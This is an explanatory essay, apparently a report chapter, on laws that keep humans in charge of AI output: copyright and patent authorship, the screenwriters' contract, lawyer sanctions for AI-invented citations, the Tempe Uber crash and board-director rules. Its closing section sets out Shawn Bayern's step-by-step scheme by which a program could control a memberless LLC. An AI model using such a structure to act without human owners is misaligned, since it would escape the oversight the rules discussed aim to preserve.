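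Human and AI contributions are easier to separate in a book. Kristina Kashtanova illustrated the comic book "Zarya of the Dawn" with Midjourney and registered the copyright without disclosing this. When the Copyright Office found out, it replaced the registration with one covering only the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures. Reprinting the book still requires permission, but anyone may reuse a single picture from it unless Kashtanova edited that picture enough to count as an author.

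The publisher that paid $500 for revisions would be in a similar position. The law requires only minimal creativity, so a day's editing might well qualify. But the publisher would own only the edits and perhaps the arrangement, so it would have a reason to pay for more human work if it wanted more protection. The rules on human review create no such incentive. A doctor's signature either satisfies the law or doesn't, so the insurer gains nothing if the doctor reads the file more carefully.

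All this depends on applicants being honest about their use of AI. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. News coverage of an art competition drew attention to one applicant's use of AI, but most applicants get no such publicity. A publisher that conceals its use of AI gets a certificate for the whole book, so the disclaimer requirement puts honest applicants at a disadvantage.

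The main deterrent comes later, if the publisher sues somebody for copying. The defendant can look for evidence of AI use, and a court may invalidate a registration if the applicant knowingly claimed material that someone or something else made. But few books are valuable enough to end up in court. In the United States, copyright also begins when a person creates a work, even without registration, so many owners never fill in the form.

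The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. A year later, the government said there were thousands of registrations for works made using AI. The increase may mean that more applicants use AI or that more of them disclose it, since neither figure can include works whose applicants didn't disclose their use of AI.

### Who counts as an inventor

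Thaler had also tried to name a machine as the inventor on a patent application. The federal appeals court for patent cases rejected this in 2022. Requiring a human inventor matters more for drugs than requiring a human author does for publishing, because copying a new drug is often much cheaper than developing and testing it. Without a patent, a company might never recover the cost of its trials.

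Under American law, an inventor is a person who conceives the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working thing. In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told examiners to rely partly on a test for joint inventors when a person had used AI. Under that test, each person must have contributed significantly. The USPTO withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now applies the same standard to every invention, whether or not the inventor used AI (USPTO, 2025). Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that if only one person was involved, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention.

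As written, the new test could be stricter, since a lone inventor must have had the whole idea, not just contributed significantly to it. But the guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, which implies that inventors need not share credit with the AI they use. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) links the change to President Trump's order to promote American leadership in AI and calls the result "pro-patent, pro-AI".

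Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and one of its suggestions works. Under a strict reading of the conception test, the molecule may have no inventor, because the chemist did not think of it. She can still argue that she conceived it by choosing the enzyme and selecting among the model's suggestions, and her employer has good reason to encourage that argument.

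A human colleague she had left out could go to court to be named as an inventor. An AI system has no such claim, so one of the usual checks on false inventorship is missing. A competitor accused of infringing the patent could demand her records and argue that the idea came from the model. As with copyright, such a challenge would probably come years later, and only if the patent was worth fighting over.

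### Britain and China

Britain has protected some works without a human author since 1988. Its copyright act treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. That person need not have chosen any of the work's words or colours, so the act allows the role to be nominal. British courts have hardly tested the provision, and in December 2024 the government asked for views on abolishing it.

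China has no such provision, but one of its courts has taken a broad view of human authorship. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man who had made a portrait of a woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that he had expressed himself through his choice of prompts and settings and his repeated adjustments. A blogger who had used the picture without permission had to apologise and pay him 500 yuan. Allen worked in much the same way, so the same reasoning might have given him the copyright in his picture.

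The generous approach of granting copyright in prompted work benefits people who prompt, but it probably protects fewer jobs. A publisher that can own everything one employee prompts has no copyright reason to keep ten illustrators. Under the American rule, the publisher at least gets stronger rights if a person draws the illustrations.

### Songs without owners

The most detailed figures on machine-made work come from music. Deezer, a French streaming company, uses software to detect tracks generated entirely by AI. In April 2026 it was receiving almost 75,000 a day, 44% of all uploads, according to *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (Deezer, 2026). By October the number was nearly 90,000, and on peak days they made up more than half of uploads, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). At that rate, the AI tracks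 Deezer receives in six days outnumber the applications the Copyright Office examines in a year.

Few people listen to AI tracks. They account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically from bots playing the tracks to collect royalties. If both figures hold, real listeners playing AI tracks account for less than half a percent of all streams. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users surveyed in November did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data showed that 57% did.

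The lack of copyright has not stopped the uploads. Someone who earns money from streams needs plays, real or fake, and loses little if others can legally copy the song. Deezer's own rules probably matter more, because the company leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and does not pay for fraudulent streams. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it benefits when other services worry about the problem.

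Musicians can lose income even if nobody prefers AI songs to theirs. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay artists according to their share of all streams. If AI tracks made up 3% of the streams on such a service, and the service paid for all of them, the uploaders would get 3% of the money paid to artists. Copyright doesn't prevent this, because the uploaders have not copied anybody's song.

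The volume of AI-generated work is harder to measure in books. In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishers on its site to three new titles a day, which still allows more than 1,000 a year. These numbers don't measure how many writers or musicians have work because their employer wanted a copyright. Companies that want a copyright are also the least likely to upload thousands of tracks without a human author.

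### The screenwriters' contract

Hollywood's screenwriters have a second route to human authorship, through their union contract. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first terms on AI in 2023 after a strike that Rutgers SMLR, a university school of labour relations, says lasted 148 days. Under these terms:

- Nothing an AI system writes counts as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work, so a machine cannot be the writer.
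- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it.

The first of these terms affects what a studio pays when it generates a draft with AI and hires a writer to improve it. If the draft counted as an earlier writer's script, the studio could pay the lower fee for a rewrite and argue that the writer deserved less credit. Because it does not count, the draft cannot reduce the writer's credit, and the studio saves much less by generating it.

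The current contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456 (90.38%), according to WGA (2026). The WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* reports a new requirement that studios notify the Guild in writing if they license writers' work for training AI.

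According to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026), the Guild had wanted studios to pay writers when licensing scripts for AI training, but the studios refused. The studios also tried to relax the minimum number of writers on a television series, another gain from the 2023 strike, but the Guild kept it. That minimum may preserve more jobs than the AI terms do, since studios must employ that many writers whatever tools they use.

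Copyright law and the contract support each other. A studio that used a machine's script unchanged would have no copyright in it, even if the studio found a way around the contract. The Copyright Office depends on what applicants choose to tell it, but the Guild has members in the writers' room who know who wrote what. However, the contract binds only the companies that sign it, and its protections could be lost in the next negotiation in 2030.

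### Control, income or a name on the form

American copyright law requires more of an author than laws on automated decisions require of a reviewer. Allen looked at hundreds of images and rejected nearly all of them. He had the time and authority to say no, and he cared about the result. An insurance doctor who reviewed automated decisions this way would easily satisfy a regulator. The Copyright Office still did not consider Allen the author, because he had approved the picture but had not formed it.

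Even so, the person who creates the work may have little power over it. When employees create something as part of their job, American law gives the copyright to their employer. The human authorship requirement therefore gives studios and publishers a reason to employ people, but those people may have to write what they are told to. A screenwriter who revises a machine's draft can keep the fee and the credit even though the studio already settled the plot in its prompt. Patents are similar, since companies usually require their scientists to sign over their inventions.

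How much creative control people keep varies from work to work, and the public record seldom shows it. A novelist who wrote every sentence and one who changed a few words in each chapter of an AI draft can fill in the same form. An inventor's contribution may be even harder to observe, because conception is a mental act.

The rule looks durable. American copyright law has referred to "authors" since 1790, and the Copyright Office refused Allen's picture under President Biden and defended the refusal under President Trump. Companies have little reason to lobby against a rule they can satisfy with light editing or avoid by not disclosing their use of AI. The rule is most likely to keep people at work where the copyright owner expects to go to court. A studio with a hit series will want drafts that prove a person wrote it, but a company selling music for hotel lobbies will not need such proof.

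## Personal liability: the lawyer who signs and the driver who watches

A lawyer can let AI write a court filing but still has to sign it, and a judge can fine the lawyer if the filing cites cases that do not exist. By November 2026, a public database listed 2,334 cases involving material invented by AI. In Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018, but did not charge Uber. Both the lawyer and the driver are held responsible for a machine's mistakes, but the lawyer has a much better chance of preventing them.

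### Why liability might make people check

A named person who has to pay for a machine's mistakes has a reason to look for them. Unlike most rules on human review, liability can therefore give the reviewer an incentive to disagree with the machine. The law also does not have to describe how to check, because someone who expects to pay will work that out.

A lawyer's incentive to check her AI tool's citations depends on the cost of checking and the chance of getting caught. Suppose her brief cites 20 cases, and checking them takes two hours, worth $600. If the tool invents a case in one brief out of 50, and somebody notices half of the inventions, not checking gives her a 1% chance of getting into trouble. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, puts the median payment by American lawyers in such cases at $3,000. She would not spend two hours checking to avoid an expected cost of $30.

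She might also lose clients or her licence. If getting caught would cost her $100,000 in all, the expected cost of not checking rises to $1,000 and checking is worthwhile. But if the tool then becomes ten times more reliable, the expected cost falls to $100 and she has reason to stop checking. So liability, like other human checks on machines, weakens as the machine improves.

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that liability should usually fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. If a lawyer files a brief with an invented citation, that person is plausibly the lawyer, who can look up the case in a few minutes. In a self-driving car accident, it is more likely to be the company that designed both the car and the driver's job.

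### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Lawyers were responsible for what they file long before generative AI. California's rule appears in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which gives the text of the state's new law on AI in legal work. A lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

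Federal courts have a similar rule, and in 2023 a judge in Manhattan applied it to two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them $5,000 and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Penalties since then have varied widely. Later in 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer who had discovered the invented cases in his filing before a hearing, said nothing, and then falsely blamed an intern. He served 90 days of the suspension. In an Oregon case, fines and fees came to $110,204 after lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months. The court said the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had admitted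 using AI and apologised when they corrected their filing.

Courts are therefore punishing dishonesty as well as carelessness. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit a mistake once somebody finds it than to prevent it. Most of the lawyers in the database also avoid severe penalties. By Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers (20%) record a professional sanction, and 158 (27%) record a payment.

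Some lawyers sign briefs they haven't had time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him seems fair, but it also makes it less risky for the next lawyer in his position to sign in a hurry.

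### Did sanctions reduce the rate?

American AI hallucination cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and 2026 already had 361 by early October. When the first case became famous in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would stop many other lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called this naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

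These numbers come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French researcher Damien Charlotin. It counts decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material that AI had made up, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits fake citations that nobody noticed. The worldwide total rose from 206 in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), to 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some of this growth comes from the search for cases, since Charlotin started the database only in April 2025.

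To know whether sanctions worked, we would need the number of invented citations per AI-assisted filing, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. If lawyers filed about 26 times as many in 2026 as in 2024, the rate could have stayed the same while cases grew from 14 to 361. AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

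The worldwide count has started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19% in six months. The fourth-quarter count was 117 by 23 November, but the quarter was little more than half over and some decisions may take time to reach the database. AI use was probably still growing, so the rate per AI-assisted filing probably fell by more than the count.

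Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, not sanctions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) raises some doubt about this explanation. It gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent decline in invented citations. GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than the best model from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so the experiment cannot rule out an improvement in the models that lawyers used in 2026.

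Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help separate the two explanations. Both groups can use better tools, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If sanctions make people check, cases involving lawyers should fall faster. The quarterly totals combine the two groups, and people without lawyers account for most of the American entries, 885 of 1,492. The evidence so far shows that sanctions did not prevent a large rise in cases over more than two years, but not how many more there would have been without them.

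Charlotin also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. This is reassuring about the courts, but less reassuring about human control of legal work. If the tools stop inventing cases, lawyers who file AI output unread will rarely get caught, and sanctions will fall whether or not lawyers still exercise judgement.

### California's law on lawyers and AI

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*. Its main rules for lawyers are:

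- A lawyer may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI.
- A lawyer who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors.
- The lawyer must tell the court about AI use in any document submitted to it.
- A filing may not contain a citation that a lawyer responsible for it has not personally verified, whether it came from AI, a colleague or an old brief.
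- Confidential information may go only into AI systems that restrict access to it.

The ban on delegation is the most ambitious rule and the hardest to apply, because the law does not define "delegate". Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) raised this problem before the bill passed. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says the law stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs". The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted by Carolino, thinks AI may still help with drafting as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgement. Neither interpretation settles whether a lawyer who asks AI for a brief, reads it once and changes two sentences has delegated the practice of law.

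The citation rule is easier to enforce because a judge can look up the case, but the legislature weakened it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes an earlier version that required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" every citation. The final law requires only that the lawyer verified it. A lawyer might argue that verifying a citation means only confirming that the case exists, though Holland & Knight suggests it may also mean checking that the case supports the argument.

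*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another Delaware case, in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking the citations. He then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. Checking only that the case names were real would have missed the problem, which is why reading the cases matters.

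The citation rule also applies only to lawyers, but people representing themselves are responsible for most of the known American cases. They still certify their filings under the older rule. Other jurisdictions are considering similar rules. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing confirm that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

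### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report:

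1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 300 feet away.
2. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept changing the classification. After each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms.
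4. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow down. Vasquez took the wheel almost at the moment of impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's arrangement switched this off whenever Uber's system was driving.

A television talent show was streaming on Vasquez's phone. The investigators found she had looked down at the phone repeatedly during the trip and looked up only about a second before the crash. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact, and they named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause.

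The investigators also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The investigators also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

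In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family out of court.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Khan applies the idea to workers who may have to answer for an algorithm's bad recommendation.

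The Tempe case fits this description only in part. Vasquez could have braked at any time, and the investigators thought she would probably have made a difference if she had been watching. But watching a car drive correctly for hours tends to make people careless. The threat of prosecution does little to prevent this, because people seldom decide to lose concentration.

Uber also had easier and more reliable ways to prevent the crash than Vasquez did. It could have kept the second operator, checked the camera footage, removed the one-second delay or left Volvo's braking on. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, monitored its drivers more closely and changed the braking. Prosecuting Vasquez may have warned other safety drivers to put their phones away, but the drivers could not make these changes themselves.

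Liability can therefore preserve a human role for a bad reason. A company may keep employing someone in the driver's seat because they take the blame for accidents, even if they prevent few of them. That person then bears a serious legal risk created by a system they have no power over.

### From safety drivers to empty seats

The safety driver was usually a temporary requirement. California's rules for testing self-driving cars required one from 2014, but in 2018 the state began to allow tests without anyone in the driver's seat. Waymo, a sister company of Google, received the first permit for such tests that October. As a company satisfied regulators, it could move from testing with a driver to testing without one, and then to carrying the public. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

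That October, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company's chief executive resigned within weeks. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Because there was no driver to blame, the penalties fell on the company and its managers, who could change the design.

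Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving unit, began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, although Aurora said the truck did not need one. No law required the observer, so the companies were free to remove the position again.

Truck drivers' unions, above all the Teamsters, want legislatures to make a human operator compulsory:

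- In Colorado, a 2025 bill would have required somebody with a commercial driver's licence aboard driverless heavy vehicles. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it.
- In California, Newsom had vetoed bills to require a human operator in heavy self-driving vehicles in 2023 and 2024. AB 33, introduced for the 2025–26 session, proposed a narrower rule for vehicles delivering commercial goods.
- In Massachusetts, the Teamsters supported proposals for compulsory human operators at the state level and in Boston during the same period.
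- In Congress, the AMERICA DRIVES Act of 2025 proposed the opposite, a national framework that would let trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard.

Opponents of driverless taxis can also win by keeping an existing law. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature.

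Requiring a human operator would preserve driving jobs for a time, but the Tempe crash casts doubt on the safety argument for such jobs. The operator could still do other useful work, such as securing a load, putting out warning signs after a breakdown or talking to the police. A law could require a person for these tasks without making them responsible for the truck's driving.

### What each of them could do

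The lawyer and the safety driver both have the authority to reject what the machine does, but they differ much more in their ability to use that authority.

| Condition | Lawyer checking a citation | Safety driver in a test car |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can read the case in an independent source | Can see the road, but not what the system is about to do |
| Time | Usually hours or days before filing | A few seconds, at an unpredictable moment |
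| Competence | Trained to read and apply cases | Able to drive, but poorly suited to long periods of watching |
| Authority | Can remove the citation or refuse to sign | Can brake or steer at any time |
| Incentive | Fines, suspension and loss of clients | Prosecution after a serious accident, and usually no penalty for a lapse that causes no harm |

The main difference is that the lawyer has more time to check the AI's work. A tired lawyer can stop and resume the next morning, and a colleague can check the result, while the driver has to be alert at the moment when something goes wrong. The extra time helps less with checking legal reasoning than with checking citations, because no database can confirm that the AI chose the best argument. A firm can also remove the advantage by giving the signer the brief ten minutes before the deadline.

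Lawyers must still answer for their filings, and California has just strengthened that duty. But some places stopped requiring a safety driver within a few years, because regulators treated the role as a precaution during testing.

### Charging the company instead

Legislators can reverse the arrangement by protecting the worker and making the company pay. AB 2575, the California healthcare bill that Newsom vetoed, would have done some of this.

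California law already bars a company that develops or uses AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the company may still be able to blame a person. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly rates a patient's infection as minor, a nurse accepts the rating, and the patient dies. The family sues the software's developer, which argues that the nurse should have overridden the rating and that her failure to do so was a superseding cause, one that breaks the legal link between the software and the death. A superseding cause can free the developer from liability altogether.

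GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) shows that the bill would have barred this defence for companies that develop, modify, select or deploy AI systems for clinical decisions. It would also have banned retaliation against health workers for relying on the system or overriding it. Workers would still have had to meet normal standards of care and follow their employer's policies, except any that required them to defer to the system.

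The final bill did not give workers immunity. The new rule did not apply to malpractice suits against licensed clinicians, and a company could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault. The developer in the example could therefore have asked the court to reduce its share of the damages, but it could not have escaped liability by pointing to the nurse's failure to intervene.

The California Hospital Association, in a coalition with doctors and insurers, said that the bill would let workers override systems without supervision and that this could harm patients. The bill did not require the Labor Commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, but Newsom still objected to the Commissioner's role. Nonalgorithmic points out that the veto message did not mention the liability rule, so Newsom's view of it is unknown. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*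 (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for, and that the two he vetoed would have protected healthcare workers.

Making the company liable gives it a reason to improve the machine and to allow its workers enough time to catch errors. But it also removes one reason for employing them. If a hospital cannot use a nurse's approval as a legal defence, it will want to keep her checking the software's output only if she prevents enough harm to justify her pay. If the software becomes reliable enough, only a separate rule, such as a licensing or staffing law, would oblige the hospital to keep her in that role.

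## Company directors who must be people

Making a company liable for its AI's mistakes does not determine who runs the company. Delaware requires every director to be a human being, and Britain requires at least one human director on each board. These rules reserve control of a whole business for people, which requiring a doctor's signature or a second pilot does not. But some people are paid to be listed as directors while others make the decisions. In the 1990s one man reportedly held more than 1,300 directorships. And in September 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a voting seat on its board, although Kazakh law requires directors to be people.

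### What the law reserves for people

Shareholders own a company but do not usually run it. They elect directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the accounts, and decide major matters such as whether to issue shares or recommend a takeover. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, each corporation's board must manage or direct its business, and every director must be "a natural person", meaning a human being. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) notes that most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the rule matters well beyond the state.

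Until 2008 a British company could have other companies as its only directors. A creditor looking for the person in charge might find a company whose own director was another company. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 required at least one director to be a natural person, which gave the authorities an individual to hold responsible. Squire Patton Boggs' *Companies Act 2006* (2010) explains that some existing companies had until October 2010 to comply. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) add that companies may still serve as the other directors.

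Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 that would require every director to be a person, with some exceptions. K&L Gates' *Ban on Corporate Directors* (2016) gave October 2016 as the expected start date. The government missed that date, and around 2024 Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors* still described the rule as not in force.

Legislators wrote these rules to deal with companies that act as directors. They also exclude software, which is not a natural person either. But they only settle who may hold the office. The law on directors' duties governs what a director has to do, and nominee directors have tested that law.

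### Directors for hire

A nominee director holds the office on someone else's behalf. Some nominees exercise their own judgement, but others sign whatever the owner sends them. The second kind flourished in the 1990s on Sark, a small island in the English Channel, because a company's tax could depend on where its directors managed it. An official British review in 1998 estimated that the island's residents, fewer than 600 people, held about 15,000 directorships.

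The High Court in London disqualified one such nominee in *Official Receiver v. Vass*. If Vass did hold 1,300 directorships and worked 1,800 hours a year, he could have given each company about 83 minutes a year.

In several cases of the period, English courts set out what they expect of a director. Directors must stay informed about the company and supervise it with their colleagues. They may delegate tasks but must still supervise the people who do them. The Court of Appeal ruled out "total abrogation of responsibility". A nominee who takes the fee and leaves everything to the owner therefore breaks the law, even if the owner is honest.

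The usual penalty is disqualification. If a company becomes insolvent and a court finds a director unfit, the court must ban that person for between two and 15 years. Directors can also accept a ban without going to court. The Insolvency Service, the British agency that investigates failed companies, says a disqualified person may not form or manage a company, directly or indirectly. The High Court held in *Re Lo-Line Electric Motors Ltd* that the main purpose of disqualification is to protect the public from people whose record shows they are a danger.

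Detection is slow because it usually begins after a company has failed. The official who handles an insolvency must report on the conduct of every director, as LexisNexis explains, but nobody has to report on the directors of a solvent company. A nominee can therefore take on hundreds of directorships before anyone asks what he does in them. Since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity to the company registrar, which confirms that they exist but not that they make any decisions.

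Nominees are still easy to find. *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies* reports that a firm called Atherton paid Neville Taylor more than £250,000 to become the sole director of over 400 companies, or roughly £600 a company. Taylor made little or no attempt to check the affairs of the 12 companies that investigators described in detail, and over £7.6 million of their assets could not be traced. Credit Connect's *Four-year ban for director at companies linked to fraudulent scheme* reports that another director linked to the scheme accepted a four-year ban in May 2026.

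Taylor's companies were part of a scheme to undermine the insolvency system, so his fee may not be typical. But it suggests how cheaply a company run by AI could satisfy a rule that requires one human director.

### A board that always agrees with its AI

Most companies will not need a nominee, because they already have directors who can follow an AI's advice. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that directors use AI to summarise board papers and argue against proposed deals, and that some boards have used it to break a stalemate. In a survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should keep making.

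Suppose an AI system recommends every price, appointment and acquisition, and the board accepts all its recommendations for three years. In Britain each director has a legal duty to exercise independent judgement. Directors who approved the recommendations without reading them would have breached this duty, but the minutes could look the same as if they had fulfilled it by studying the recommendations and agreeing with them.

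British law treats a person whose instructions a company's directors usually follow as a "shadow director", who also owes duties to the company. If the instructions come from software, there may be no shadow director, although an owner who sets the software's goals might qualify.

American courts mostly examine how a board reached its decision. Under the business judgement rule, they will not second-guess directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith. In the best-known case of directors failing this test, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had been grossly negligent in approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. An AI system could help a careless board avoid the same ruling by writing the briefing papers, suggesting questions for the directors to ask and drafting minutes that record a thorough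 discussion.

Delaware law sets some limits on how far boards can delegate their judgement. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* notes that a board can delegate almost all its authority to committees, but the committee members must be directors. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff, or from any other "person" they have chosen with care for their expertise. An AI system isn't a person, so directors who rely on one directly may not be protected. The board's position is much stronger if the finance director presents the AI's analysis under her own name.

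*AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) similarly warns that South African directors who adopt a model's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the country's business judgement rule.

Legislatures can also loosen such limits quickly. In 2024 a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Laster, relied on section 141 to strike down much of an agreement that required a company's board to get its founder's approval for many decisions. Within months, the state legislature changed the law to let companies make such agreements with shareholders.

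### An AI system with a vote

On 26 September 2025, the Kazakh government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of the Samruk-Kazyna fund rather than keeping it as an adviser. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI took part in six of its seven meetings that year. A human director elected in December attended none of his three meetings.

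Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural persons to be directors. Samruk-Kazyna, the fund with the AI system SKAI on its board, answered a shareholders' association by citing a separate law that lets the government elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, objects that this law covers who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. He also asks who signs SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing, as it did at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. If an employee signs, that may count as delegating a director's functions, which Kazakh law forbids. Ospanov advises investors to get a promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

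Birchall reports that the financial regulator also says the appointment breaks the law. SKAI has nevertheless kept its seat. A 2026 draft listing document for a railway company the fund owns, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX), calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". In May the Kazakh stock exchange said the board "consists of eight people", counting SKAI along with seven humans (KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026)).

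SKAI's vote can matter only when the board's seven human members are almost evenly divided. It probably has more influence through the analysis it gives them, which it could provide without a seat. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial intelligence as a strategic tool* sets a target of making up to 70% of decisions with AI support across the companies the fund owns. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company created a non-voting boardroom post for an AI "observer", which follows the discussion and makes recommendations.

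SKAI may not be unique. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, though this remained "very uncommon".

### Companies without human members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software could control a company without sitting on a board. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business that needs no board. Its owners, called members, can write almost any rules they like into a contract called the operating agreement.

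1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the company and then withdraws, leaving it without any members.
4. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue. The program is not a legal person, but it controls one.

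Under many state laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern suggests avoiding this by having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written the most detailed reply, thinks courts would refuse to read the statutes this way. Scherer argues that legislators assumed people would stand behind an LLC, and that nothing suggests they meant to create companies that nobody owns. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks Bayern is right about the law but considers the result dangerous. LoPucki doubts that legislatures would stop it, because states compete for company registration fees and a company barred from one state can register in another.

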